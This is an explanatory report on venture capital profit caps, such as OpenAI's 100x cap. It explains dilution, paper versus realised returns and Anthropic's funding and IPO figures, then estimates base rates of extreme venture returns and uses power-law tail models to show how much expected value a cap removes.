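# Base rates of extreme venture returns and the design of profit caps

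## What is a profit cap, and when does it bind?

A profit cap limits what an investor may receive from a company, and anything beyond the limit goes to another party. Ordinary shares have no such limit, so someone who owns 5% of a company owns 5% of whatever it turns out to be worth.

The best-known profit cap is OpenAI's. When it set up a company that could take investors' money, OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned everything above that to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone. Weiss (2026), in the law review article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, writes that the cap was also meant to make shareholders less likely to put financial results ahead of the public interest.

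Both purposes depend on the cap taking effect, or at least on investors believing that it might. Working out when the cap takes effect requires some knowledge of startup finance, because a company's growth and its investors' return are different.

### Rounds, valuations and dilution

Startups usually raise money in a series of rounds, first a "seed" round and then Series A, Series B and so on. In each round the company creates new shares and sells them at a negotiated price. That price multiplied by the total number of shares gives the company's valuation. The pre-money valuation is the company's worth just before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation includes the cash. The NYU Entrepreneurial Institute's *Why Founder Dilution Matters, and What You Can Do About It* (2025) gives an example in which investors put $2 million into a company with a pre-money valuation of $6 million,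 so the post-money valuation is $8 million and the investors own a quarter of the company.

An investor's entry valuation is the value put on the whole company when the investor buys in. The calculations below use the post-money figure, since dividing the investment by it gives the investor's percentage ownership.

Later rounds shrink, or dilute, that percentage, because the company issues new shares to other people. Carta, a firm that keeps ownership records for startups, lists the common causes in its explainer *Share dilution* as raising money, buying other companies and attracting staff. Dilution need not make anyone poorer, since the new capital may raise the company's value enough to compensate. Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, gives typical amounts of dilution from more than 1,000 rounds that software startups raised in the six months to July 2026.

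| Round | Median valuation | Median amount raised | Median share of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $24.3 million | $4.1 million | 18% |
| Series A | $80 million | $14.4 million | 18% |
| Series B | $191 million | $25 million | 12% |
| Series C | $391 million | nearly $40 million | under 10% |
| Series D | $789 million | $63 million | 8% |

A seed investor who bought no more shares in the four later rounds would keep about 60% of the original percentage at these medians. This is a rough estimate because the rows come from different companies and stock for employees dilutes everyone further.

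Now suppose an investor puts $10 million into a company at a post-money valuation of $100 million, and so owns 10%. The next round sells 20% of the company to newcomers, which leaves the investor with 8%. Another round of the same size leaves 6.4%. A third round, together with new stock for employees, brings the stake down to 5%. The company then reaches a value of $20 billion. The investor's 5% is worth $1 billion, which is 100 times the original $10 million, although the company's value has risen 200-fold. Dilution accounts for the missing factor of two:

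return multiple = (company value now ÷ entry valuation) × fraction of the original percentage kept

Here that is 200 × 0.5 = 100.

Real companies can dilute their early investors more heavily. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the funding history of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on its page *Anthropic stock*. Anthropic sold shares at $11.23 each in May 2023, at a valuation of $4.55 billion, and at $589.01 each in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. The valuation rose about 212-fold but the share price rose only about 52-fold, so an investor from 2023 kept roughly a quarter of their original percentage stake.

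Headline figures can leave out part of this. New investors in the May 2026 round bought about 6% of Anthropic at the full price, but the figures on Forge imply that existing holders' percentages had fallen by about a tenth since February. The round also included shares priced at $20.93 and $50.48, probably from older agreements that converted into stock, which may explain some of the gap.

Entry valuation matters as much as dilution. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on investors who bought in late. One of them, Notable Capital, invested in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion. When Anthropic listed at roughly $1.5 trillion, its valuation had grown about 24-fold and Notable's stake was worth about 15 times its cost. GIC, a Singaporean investment fund, cannot have made the 15x that the headline attributes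 to all three investors. It first bought at $183 billion and invested more than $4.5 billion over three rounds for about 1% of the company. That stake was worth $15 billion at listing, a little over three times what GIC had invested. Investors can maintain their percentage by buying in every round, but buying at higher valuations lowers their overall multiple.

### Multiples, annual returns and paper gains

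A return multiple is the amount an investor gets back divided by the amount invested, so it doesn't account for time. A 100x return is about 58% a year over ten years and about 26% a year over twenty. An investor who makes 10x in five years earns the same annual rate as one who makes 100x in ten. A cap set as a fixed multiple therefore allows a higher annual return to investors whose companies succeed quickly than to those who have to wait longer.

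Most of the multiples in the news are also paper returns, gains measured by the latest share price but not yet turned into cash. Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, the venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of stock (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the following day at $88.91. At those prices, each stake was worth about $33.6 billion and then $26.8 billion, a loss of nearly $7 billion in paper gains.

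Even the company's total value depends on which shares are counted. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put Anthropic at $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, with the shares at $97.17. Dina put it at $1.6 trillion a day later, although the share price had fallen. The higher figure is "fully diluted", so it includes stock options and other shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. The lower one presumably leaves them out. The price per share is therefore a better guide than a headline valuation to whether a cap has taken effect.

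An IPO does not by itself pay early investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US regulator before the sale, separates new shares sold by the company from shares sold by existing holders, and states that the company receives nothing from the latter. Issuing new shares dilutes every holder, and early investors turn their paper gains into cash in the offering only if they sell their own shares. According to Dina, $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion raised went to the company, so existing holders received at most $1.9 billion from it.

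A realised return, by contrast, is fixed when the shares are sold. The bankruptcy estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, had a large holding in Anthropic. The sales to individual buyers listed in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* work out to about $30 a share. By May 2026 new investors were paying almost twenty times that price. The later gain belonged to the buyers, not the estate.

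### What a capped investor owns

With these terms the definition is short. A capped claim pays the smaller of two amounts: what the investor would have received without the cap, and the cap itself. If the investor put in I, the cap is m times the investment, and the uncapped payoff is U, then

investor receives min(U, m × I)

residual claimant receives U − m × I if that is positive, and otherwise nothing

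The residual claimant receives the money left over after the capped investors have been paid in full. At OpenAI this was the nonprofit. Under the structure Weiss describes, the nonprofit also shared the company's economic rights with investors and employees, so its residual claim was in addition to an ordinary stake.

For the investor with $10 million in the company and 5% of it after dilution, a cap of 100x gives these results:

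| Company value | Stake without a cap | Investor receives | Residual claimant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $60 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

TechCrunch used the same figures when OpenAI announced its structure, writing that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after generating $1 billion.

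A profit cap starts to bind when the company's value reaches the entry valuation times the cap multiple, divided by the fraction of the original percentage stake that the investor has kept. In the example, that value is $100 million × 100 ÷ 0.5, or $20 billion. Leaving out the fraction can greatly understate the threshold. If Anthropic's May 2023 investors had accepted a 100x cap, multiplying their entry valuation by 100 would give a threshold of $455 billion, which Anthropic had passed by May 2026. But they had kept only a quarter of their original percentage, so the true threshold would have been about $1.84 trillion, and their actual multiple in May 2026 was 52.

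A cap on "profit" may or may not count the return of the original stake. Under a 2x cap, investors can double their money if the stake counts and triple it if it doesn't, but at 100x the difference hardly matters. A cap on shares also covers only what the shares pay, so it leaves out other benefits of investing. Weiss points out that some shareholders can profit through commercial dealings between the startup and firms connected to them, and that large technology companies often invest more for early access to technology than for financial gain.

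### Three meanings of "binding"

A cap binds when the investor would have received more without it, so the cap changes who gets the money. People use "binds" for three situations that can occur years apart.

A cap binds in the strictest sense, in cash, when the investor has received payments up to the limit and the next dollar goes to the residual claimant. In the example, this means the investor has received $1 billion through dividends or a sale. A later fall in the company's value does not undo this.

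A cap can also bind on paper, before any payout, if selling the stake at the current valuation would bring in more than the limit. Suppose the company in the example reaches $24 billion. The stake would be worth 120 times its cost without the cap, so the cap binds. It may stop binding if the valuation falls. Anthropic's stock fell by about 20% from its opening price to its close the next day, and a fall of that size would take the example company to about $19 billion, back under the threshold.

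In the third sense, a cap binds before anyone invests, when the chance of reaching it lowers what investors will pay. Suppose a $10 million investment has a 2% chance of returning $3 billion and a 98% chance of returning nothing. The average payoff is $60 million without a cap. A 100x cap cuts the winning payoff to $1 billion and the average to $20 million. An investor who requires an average of at least $30 million would accept the uncapped deal but would reject the capped one or ask for a lower entry valuation, so the cap costs the company money before it has grown at all. If the best possible outcome were 80x, the same cap would cost nothing.

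There is some evidence of this at OpenAI. Weiss cites a Reuters report that the company's $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 depended on it changing its corporate structure and removing the investors' profit cap within two years. Those investors had only just put their money in, so they were objecting to a limit they might reach later. Because the condition also covered the corporate structure, it is unclear how much the cap alone would have reduced the price.

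A cap's expected cost depends on how likely very large outcomes are, and the 2% in the example was made up. A real estimate requires base rates for returns of 10, 50 and 100 times the investment, meaning how often such returns have occurred in a comparable set of past investments. These rates need careful estimation because startup returns roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which a few huge successes can make up much of the total.

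An investor who gains nothing above the cap may want the company to take different risks than an ordinary shareholder would, and may not invest at all if the cap is too low.

The last question is what current prices reveal about the future buyers expect. Investors now value some AI developers at more than a trillion dollars, and anyone who buys at that price needs the company to become enormous to make even 10x. Buyers' expectations are hard to infer from the price, because a high price can reflect either a small chance of an extraordinary outcome or a good chance of a merely large one. A cap could sharply reduce the investor's return in the first case and have little or no effect in the second.

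## How often does a venture investment return 10, 50 or 100 times its cost?

Roughly one venture investment in twenty returns at least 10 times its cost. The best estimate for 100 times is about one early-stage investment in 250, though the evidence would also fit one in 500 or one in 100. A 10x cap would therefore bind fairly often, while a 100x cap would bind very rarely.

The 10x figure is more reliable than the 100x figure because several separate datasets give similar estimates for it, while the 100x figure is based on a few dozen companies. Venture funds rarely publish results for individual deals, so both figures come from private records summarised by investors and data firms, who each counted something slightly different.

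### What investors got at exit

The most widely used count of venture returns at exit comes from the investment firm Correlation Ventures. An exit is when investors can turn a stake into cash, usually because the company goes public or another company buys it. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports the firm's results for more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013, where a financing is one round raised by one company. About 65% of the financings returned less than they cost, 10% returned at least 5x, 4% returned at least 10x, and only about 0.4–0.5% returned 50x or more.

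Levine, a venture capitalist, was testing his industry's rule of thumb that a third of investments fail, a third return the money invested and a third do well. The actual results were much worse. He calculated that a $100 million fund with 20 average investments would have roughly doubled its money before fees, a return of about 10% a year.

Correlation later repeated the analysis and found little change. Levine's *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* reports that almost two thirds of financings in the decade before the second analysis lost money and fewer than 4% returned at least 10 times their cost, although stock markets had been strong. That decade overlaps with the period of the first study, so the two results are not independent.

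The same firm also counted returns by company. LifeSciVC's *Winners’ Circle* (2013), a post on a biotech investing blog, covers 7,976 exits from 2003 to 2013. In 821 of them, at least one investor made 5x or more. An average of 29 companies a year gave at least one investor more than 10x, or about 4% of exits over the period. This count is generous because a company qualifies even if only one early investor did well.

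Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, has a longer record, covering just over 7,000 investments those funds made between 1985 and 2014. About half lost money, while 6% returned at least 10x and produced 60% of total returns, according to Evans's *In praise of failure*. Some of the later deals had almost certainly not reached an exit by 2014, so part of the total is probably unrealized. Evans gives no count of 100x deals, but deals that passed 10x averaged 26.7x in funds that returned 3x to 5x overall and 64.3x in funds that returned more than 5x. The 64.3x average would be hard to reach without a few deals well beyond 100x.

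European results were poorer. The European Investment Fund (EIF), a public body that invests in venture funds, has published the outcomes of 2,065 early-stage investments that exited between 1996 and 2015. About 70% lost money and only 4% returned more than 5x, so the share above 10x must be smaller. Weighted by the amount invested, the average exit returned 1.16x and the median returned 0.12x.

### What companies are worth on paper

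*What Percent of Series A Startups Become 10x Winners* (Walker, 2025) used Carta's records to compare the October 2025 valuations of 8,647 US companies with their Series A valuations. About half had never risen much above their Series A valuation. Of the full sample, 97 companies (1.1%) had grown at least 50x in valuation, 44 (0.5%) at least 100x and 5 (0.06%) more than 500x.

Companies need time to grow this much. Of those that raised their Series A from 2017 to 2020, 15% were worth at least 10x as much by 2025. For the 2017 group, the share was 22%. The 2021 group has done much worse, partly because its entry valuations were high.

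Walker (2026), in *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes*, found that among 5,700 startups that raised seed rounds from 2016 to 2020, about 6% were at some point worth 50 times their seed valuation. That is more than five times the Series A share. Seed valuations are lower, and all of these companies had at least five years to grow. Because the method uses each company's highest valuation, a startup that peaked in the 2021 boom and then collapsed still counts as a success.

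In the table, "paper" marks cells based on valuations without an exit, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

| Sample | Reported by | 10x or more | 50x or more | 100x or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, over 21,000 financings, 2004–2013 | Levine | 4% | 0.4–0.5% | – |
| Correlation, later update | Levine | under 4% | – | – |
| Correlation, 7,976 exits, 2003–2013, best investor in each | LifeSciVC | about 4% | – | – |
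| Horsley Bridge, about 7,000 investments, 1985–2014 | Evans | 6% (probably part paper) | – | – |
| European Investment Fund, 2,065 exits, 1996–2015 | EIF | under 4% | – | – |
| Carta, 8,647 Series A companies, growth in valuation | Walker | 15% (paper, 2017–2020 rounds only) | 1.1% (paper) | 0.5% (paper) |
| Carta, 5,700 seed companies, 2016–2020, peak growth in valuation | Walker | – | about 6% (paper) | – |

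### Why the counts differ

Some of the spread comes from whether a study counts companies or financings. Suppose a company raises five rounds and its first investors make 100x, while later investors, who paid more per share, earn lower multiples. That is one 100x success if we count companies, but one success and four lesser results if we count financings. Correlation's main figures are per financing, so they mix first rounds, where 100x is possible, with late rounds, where it almost never happens.

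Results differ when measured by dollars instead of deals, because investors put more money into companies that already look safe. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, reports that the 6% of Horsley Bridge deals that returned more than 10x received only 4.5% of the dollars. In Correlation's update, 64% of financings but only 51% of dollars lost money, according to Wccftech's *VCs Lose a Lot of Money Hunting for the 10x Return*. The share above 10x in that update was under 4% by either measure, so the choice of measure matters more for losses than for large wins.

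The chance of a large multiple depends on the stage of the investment. *Some more data on Venture outcomes* (Levine, 2014) uses the records of StepStone, another investor in venture funds, on more than 3,000 companies that exited between 1971 and 2012. The sample leans towards better funds. Funds of less than $250 million made more than 3x on 23% of their companies, while funds of more than $500 million did so on fewer than 10%. Larger funds invest more in each company, usually in more mature companies at higher valuations, which leaves less room for a large multiple.

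Carta's figures also measure a company's growth, and dilution makes the investor's return smaller. At the medians given earlier for Series B, C and D, a Series A investor who bought no more shares would keep about 73% of the original percentage, so the company would have to grow about 137-fold for that investor to make 100x. An investor who kept half would need 200-fold growth. If the counts follow a power law between 100x and 500x, about 29 of Carta's companies had passed 137x and about 17 had passed 200x. The share of Series A investments at 100x on paper would then be 0.2–0.3%, compared with 0.5% in the table.

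Two investors in the same company can also earn very different returns depending on when they sell. Tiscali, an Italian internet provider, listed at €3.75 a share in October 1999 and peaked at €61.59 in March 2000. One early investor sold for more than 100x. Another sold 18 months later and, according to the EIF, made about 2.5x.

### Unfinished and missing companies

Many companies in any recent sample have neither failed nor exited, and analysts have to decide how to count them. *VC Returns by Series* (Stanfill and Klees, 2020), from PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies, gives a total return of 364% for Series A investments that exited. Stanfill and Klees estimated that 24.4% of Series A investments reach an exit, and when they treated the money in the rest as lost, the total return was 13%.

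That method counts a healthy company that hasn't exited yet as a total loss. The next instalment of the series, *VC Returns by Series* (Stanfill, 2021), dropped the adjustment and used only companies with a known outcome. This lowered the estimated Series A failure rate from 76% to 23.6%, which Stanfill thought was too low because startups that fail early seldom announce it.

The cleanest solution is to wait until ventures have had time to exit. *Return to Venture Capital in the Aggregate* (Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan, 2020) follows 17,242 ventures that raised their first money between 1980 and 2006 until they exited or until 2018, so even the youngest had about twelve years. But the results describe a market from a generation ago.

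Using the latest valuation is quicker, but valuations go stale. The average unicorn (a private company worth at least $1 billion) last raised money more than two and a half years ago, according to PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*. US unicorns were worth $2.4 trillion in 2023 at their last reported prices, but PitchBook estimated their value that year at $1.9 trillion. Cash has also been slow to arrive. By the end of 2025, only about a third of the venture funds started in 2021 had paid anything back to investors, according to Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*.

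Other companies drop out of the data. PitchBook's *VC Exit Predictor*, the documentation for a forecasting model, notes that many startup failures are never disclosed, so it treats more than six years without a new funding round as a sign of failure. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026), a study of 26,522 startups, sets the limit at three years and counts the investment as worth zero after that. It acknowledges that some of these companies may have stopped needing investors' money.

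Data sets that leave out failures overstate the share of large wins because they count too few investments. If one company in five is missing from a data set and all the missing companies failed, a reported 0.5% share of 100x winners is really 0.4%.

### Cochrane's correction

The best-known attempt to deal with these gaps is John Cochrane's *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2004), which used a database of 16,613 financing rounds in 7,765 companies from 1987 to June 2000. By then, 21.4% of the rounds had led to an IPO, 20.4% to an acquisition and 9% to a closure, and 45.5% were in companies that were still private. The rest were in companies that had registered for an IPO but not completed it. Cochrane could calculate a return for about three quarters of the IPOs and a quarter of the acquisitions, or roughly one round in five. The average return on those was 698%.

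Averaging only the measurable returns overstates how well venture investments do, because a company is more likely to go public or find a buyer after its value has risen. Cochrane illustrates this with an extreme case in which every company goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every measured return would then be 10x, however the typical company performed.

Exit timing is still informative in that case. If 10% of companies go public within a year, the best 10% of one-year outcomes must start at 10x. Exits in later years help separate average growth from volatility, because average growth accumulates in proportion to time, while the spread of outcomes grows only with the square root of time.

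Cochrane's full model works the same way with more realistic assumptions. It starts each investment at a value of $1 and moves it forward three months at a time. In each step the logarithm of the value changes by an amount that depends partly on the stock market and partly on chance, with the chance part drawn from a bell curve. The company may then exit, with a probability that rises smoothly with its value V:

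probability of exit = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(ln V − b)))

Here b is the company value at which an exit has a 50% chance, and a sets how sharply that chance rises around b. A company that doesn't exit may close if its value has fallen below a certain point. Otherwise it stays private and enters the next three-month period.

Given values for average growth, volatility and exit odds, the model assigns a probability to every record in the database, including "still private in June 2000". Cochrane chose the values that made the actual records most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Companies without a measured return also affect the estimates, because a long wait with no exit is evidence of modest growth.

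The correction lowered the average return from 698% to 59%. Part of that drop is a change of units, since 698% is the total return up to the exit and 59% is an annual rate. Annualising the uncorrected returns gives a useless average of 3.7 billion percent, because a few companies doubled in value within weeks.

Even the 59% average annual return overstates the return on a typical company. The median of the estimated distribution grows by only about 16% a year. The average is higher because volatility of 89% a year produces a few enormous gains. Cochrane compares venture investments to options, which have a small chance of a huge payoff.

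The result held up when Cochrane left out everything after 1997, and again when he treated every company still private in 2000 as worthless. But it depends on the assumption that a company's value, not its age, determines its odds of an exit, which Cochrane calls unrealistic for very young and very old companies.

His data also allow a rough estimate for 100x. The natural logarithms of the measured returns at exit fit a bell curve with a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 1.35. On that curve, about 18% of exits return more than 10x, 1.8% more than 50x and 0.45% more than 100x. Only about 42% of rounds had led to an exit, so these exits make up about 7.6%, 0.75% and 0.19% of all rounds.

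These figures assume that the exits with no recorded price did as well as the others, which is generous. They also leave out later successes among the companies that were still private. The measured returns were about twice as spread out as the curve predicts, so the real tail may be fatter. But some of that extra spread is error. For example, the database had missed every Yahoo round after the first, so it credited the seed investors with gains that belonged to later investors.

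### A range for 100x

Rough estimates of how often a venture investment returns 100x range from about 0.2% to 0.4%. Among Carta's Series A companies, the rate is 0.2–0.3% after dilution, but these are paper returns and many of the companies are still young. Cochrane's data give about 0.2% for rounds at all stages. Correlation has no 100x figure, but about 45% of the companies in Carta's sample that reached 50x also reached 100x. Applying that proportion to Correlation's 50x deals gives a 100x rate of about 0.2% of financings. If half of Correlation's financings were late rounds with almost no chance of 100x, the early-stage rate would be about 0.4%.

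Exit sizes give another estimate of the rate. *$1B Funds Require Outcomes That Are Rarer Than You Think*, a blog post by the venture firm Founder Collective, reports that of about 100,000 venture-backed companies founded since 2000, fewer than 100 have had exits now worth more than $10 billion. A Series A investor who buys in at a valuation of $50 million and keeps half of the original percentage needs the company to reach $10 billion to make 100x, and fewer than 0.1% have done so. Many of the 100,000 never raised a Series A, so the rate among those that did would be higher, perhaps 0.2%. A seed investor who buys in at $10 million and also keeps half needs only $2 billion. The median of the 500 largest exits is $2.7 billion, so at least 250 companies, or 0.25% of the total, have passed that mark, and some of the rest are still private or too young to have reached it.

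The highest estimate for 100x returns comes from Carta's seed companies. If they become rarer above 50x at the same rate as the Series A companies, between 1% and 1.5% of them would have returned 100x to a seed investor at their peak price. Few investors sell at the peak.

A defensible range for the chance that an early-stage investment returns 100 times its cost is therefore 0.2% to 1%, with Series A investments more likely to fall in the lower half and seed investments in the upper half. A reasonable single figure is around 0.4%, or one in 250. Carta's 0.5% is based on 44 companies at 100x, and chance alone could easily have produced anything from 32 to 59, which would put the rate between 0.4% and 0.7%. The choices about how to treat dilution, unfinished companies and peak prices add more uncertainty than this counting error.

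It is less clear whether a skilled investor should expect better odds. Dixon shows that the best funds have both more 10x deals and bigger ones, but sorting funds by their results guarantees a pattern like this, because lucky funds end up in the top group too. Knicker and colleagues compared real portfolios with random ones drawn from the same years, industries and regions, and found no difference in how often they reached high multiples. Their test can't settle the question for 100x, because they had no valuations and instead compared the size of each funding round with the one before it, and rounds rarely grow by close to 100 times in one step.

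Returns depend at least as much on when an investment was made as on who made it. Cambridge Associates' *Venture Capital Disrupts Itself* ranks the top 100 investments of each year from 1995 to 2012 by dollar gains. The ten best from 1995 returned 137 times their combined cost. The top 100 averaged 32.8x for investments made before 2000 and 7.8x for later ones, though some of the later ones had had little time to grow by the end of 2014. A 100x cap would have taken a large part of the gains from the best deals of 1995, but many of the biggest winners of the following decade would not have come close to it.

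## How much of the expected return lies above a cap?

About one early-stage investment in 250 returns 100 times its cost, so a 100x cap rarely binds. It can still remove a large part of the expected return. In the earlier example, a cap with a 2% chance of binding cut the average payoff from $60 million to $20 million.

For a typical early-stage investment, roughly a fifth of the expected return probably lies above 100x. That estimate is weak because it depends on how quickly the odds fall at multiples that very few companies have reached. Some published estimates would put three quarters or nearly all of the expected return above the cap.

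### Power laws and lognormals

Crawford, Aguinis and colleagues (2015) examined more than 12,000 young firms and found that 48 of 49 variables were highly skewed. Researchers agree that the results of young companies are very uneven, but they disagree about which skewed distribution describes venture returns. There are two main candidates.

The returns at exit in Cochrane's data roughly followed a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms formed an approximate bell curve. Such a distribution arises when a company's value rises or falls by a random percentage in each period.

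A power law is simpler to write down. For winners, meaning investments that return at least their cost,

chance that a winner returns more than x = x^(−a)

Here a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means more extreme outcomes. Many studies report the density exponent α instead, which equals a + 1, so an α of 2.3 corresponds to an a of 1.3.

On a power law, doubling the multiple always divides the odds of exceeding it by the same number. With a = 1.3, that number is about 2.5, whether the multiple goes from 10x to 20x or from 1,000x to 2,000x. On a lognormal, that number grows as the multiple rises. On Cochrane's curve, it is 2.3 from 10x to 20x, 5 from 100x to 200x, and about 12 from 1,000x to 2,000x.

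The two curves are therefore hard to tell apart at 10x or 20x, where most of the data on large wins is. They separate at higher multiples, where a sample may include only a handful of companies, and the effect of a profit cap depends on that part of the curve.

| Curve | Expected return above 10x | Above 100x | Above 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal (Cochrane's fit to exits) | 42% | 4% | 0.04% |
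| Power law, a = 1.3 (winners only) | 39% | 19% | 10% |

In this table, returns above 100x are more common under the lognormal (0.45% of exits) than under the power law (0.25% of winners). But lognormal returns seldom go far above 100x, so a cap at that level removes little of the expected return. How much a cap removes therefore depends on the shape of the tail as well as on how often returns exceed the cap.

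### AngelList's estimates

AngelList runs a platform through which individuals invest in startups. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) examines the platform's 1,808 investments that were made before Series C, were at least a year old, and had either exited or changed in valuation. Among those that had made money, the best-fitting density exponent was about 2.3, and 1% had returned at least 22x.

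Othman also fitted a lognormal. It matched the smaller multiples closely but began to diverge from the data at around 10x. The platform's best investment had returned more than 100x, which was virtually impossible under the fitted lognormal, so he rejected the lognormal in favour of the power law.

That test rules out only the lognormal fitted to this sample, not lognormals in general. Cochrane's lognormal has a wider spread and allows returns above 100x. Many of the AngelList returns were also only on paper, and AngelList acknowledges in its disclaimer that there may be selection bias in the deals its funds could reach.

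Six months earlier, Othman (2019) had reported a more extreme result in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, with α below 2 for seed investments, so a was below 1. A power law with these values has no finite average. The average return tends to rise as you sample more investments, because occasionally one outweighs all the earlier ones. Othman concluded that seed investors should put money into every "credible" deal, since missing the best one could cost more than investing in all the bad ones.

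Differences in holding period and deal stage help reconcile the two results. In a 2019 Kauffman Fellows interview, *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList*, Othman explained that the infinite average appears only after a little over five years of a startup's life. The 2020 sample included companies held for only a year and mixed seed deals with Series A and B deals. Later rounds have less room to grow. Othman compared missing a seed deal that returns 5,000x with missing a Series D deal that returns perhaps 5x. A 100x cap would not reduce the return on that Series D deal.

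### Why growth and waiting produce a power law

A simple model shows why it matters how long a company takes to exit. In *Power Laws in Venture*, a 2015 post on the blog Reaction Wheel, the investor Jerry Neumann assumes that a company's value grows at a constant rate g, so after T years it has multiplied by e^(gT). He also assumes that the company has the same chance of an exit at every moment, with an average wait of i years, so the chance that it has not exited after T years is e^(−T/i).

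To return more than x, a company must go T = ln(x)/g years without exiting. Putting that into the second expression gives

chance of returning more than x = x^(−1/(g × i))

This is a power law with a = 1/(g × i). Neumann used an average wait of four years and growth of 30% a year, which is a continuous rate of about 26%. These values give a = 0.96.

With these numbers, the average is infinite because value grows faster than companies exit. About 22% of the remaining companies exit each year, and each of the other 78% becomes worth 30% more. Since 0.78 × 1.30 is about 1.01, the total value of the remaining companies rises slightly every year, and the sum of exit values over all years has no limit. If growth were 20% a year, the product would be about 0.93 and the average would be finite. In venture capital, the growth and exit rates are close.

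Neumann compared this prediction with 16 estimates from venture funds, angel investors and fast-growing firms. The estimated density exponents ranged from 1.68 to 2.27, and 14 were below 2. But some of the estimates describe revenue growth and others the results of whole funds. Neumann calculated many of them himself from summary charts and thought they were accurate to within about 0.1 to 0.2. An error of that size could move several of the estimates across 2.

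The model's weakest assumption is constant growth. At 30% a year, a company needs nearly 18 years to reach 100x and more than 26 to reach 1,000x. Neumann notes that growth slows as companies get larger. In AngelList's data, Othman found that growth dropped in the second year after the seed round and kept falling. According to the Kauffman interview, a company can expect to grow about as much in its third and fourth years together as in its first. Slowing growth makes very high multiples rarer than the model predicts, so the curve bends downwards as a lognormal does.

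### Other evidence for an exponent below 1

The 2019 result also came from a model, which Koh and Othman (2020) describe in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* as theoretical and fitted to AngelList's data. They tested more directly whether the average return is infinite. If it is, investors who hold more companies should earn higher average returns. Across 10,665 portfolios on the platform, each additional company was associated with a 0.069 percentage point higher average annual return, or almost 7 points for a portfolio of 100 companies compared with a portfolio of one.

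Koh and Othman point out that better investors may also make more investments. Another problem is that they averaged annual returns, while the infinite average applies to multiples. An investment might return either 4x or nothing after four years, with equal odds. Someone who makes one such investment earns either 41% a year or −100%, which averages to about −29%. Someone who makes a hundred gets back about 2x, or 19% a year. The expected multiple is 2x in both cases. Spreading money across companies therefore raises the average annual return even when the tail is ordinary, so the pattern Koh and Othman found is weak evidence for an a below 1.

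Othman has since narrowed the claim. In *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?* (2025), he says the low exponent holds only down to a "credible deal threshold", below which outcomes worsen faster than entry prices fall. Nobody has a reliable way to find that threshold in advance. In the 2019 interview, he said the credible deals in his data were historical winners on AngelList, which gives no guidance about the future.

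In *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction*, Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), who work at the venture firm Moonfire, used Correlation, AngelList and Horsley Bridge data and their own. Their preferred fit, which starts at a minimum return of 0.35x, has α = 2.05, so a = 1.05, between the two AngelList figures.

### The average payoff under a cap

These exponents translate directly into the cost of a cap. Take a winner whose return follows the power law from 1x upwards, and cap it at K times the investment. The average capped payoff is 1, which every winner gets, plus the sum of the chances of passing each further level up to K. Adding up x^(−a) from 1 to K gives

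average payoff under the cap = (a − K^(1−a)) / (a − 1)

When a is greater than 1, K^(1−a) shrinks towards zero as the cap rises, and the uncapped average is a/(a − 1). Subtracting the capped average from the uncapped one and dividing by the uncapped one leaves

share of expected value above the cap = K^(1−a) / a

With a = 1.3, the average winner returns 4.3x without a cap and 3.5x with a 100x cap, so the cap removes 19% of the average return. Only one winner in 400 returns more than 100x. Those winners return 433x on average, so the cap removes an average of 333x from each.

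When a equals 1, the formula divides by zero, and the capped average is 1 + ln K instead. When a is 1 or less, the uncapped average is infinite but the capped average stays small.

| Tail exponent a | Average winner, no cap | Average winner, 100x cap | Share above 10x | Share above 100x | Share above 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0x | 2.8x | 21% | 7% | 2% |
| 1.3 (Othman, 2020) | 4.3x | 3.5x | 39% | 19% | 10% |
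| 1.05 (Farina and colleagues) | 21x | 5.1x | 85% | 76% | 67% |
| 1.0 | infinite | 5.6x | all | all | all |
| 0.96 (Neumann's model) | infinite | 6.1x | all | all | all |

The formula covers only winners, but including the losers changes little. If half of all investments lose money and return a fifth of their cost on average, the share of expected return above 100x falls from 19.3% to 18.5% at a = 1.3.

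The capped investor's expected return varies much less with the exponent, from 2.8x to 6.1x across the table, than the uncapped average, which ranges from 3x to infinity. Almost all the uncertainty therefore falls on the residual claimant, who receives the returns above the cap, the part of the distribution that nobody can measure well.

### Checking the formula against the data

With a = 1.3, the formula predicts that 1.8% of winners return more than 22x, but AngelList observed 1%. If about half of the 1,808 investments made money, that is nine companies instead of the predicted sixteen. Chance would produce such a gap only about one time in 25. More likely, the power law starts somewhere above 1x, which Othman's fitting method allows. A power law that started at 1x and matched the observed 1% would need a = 1.49, which would cut the share of expected return above 100x from 19% to 7%.

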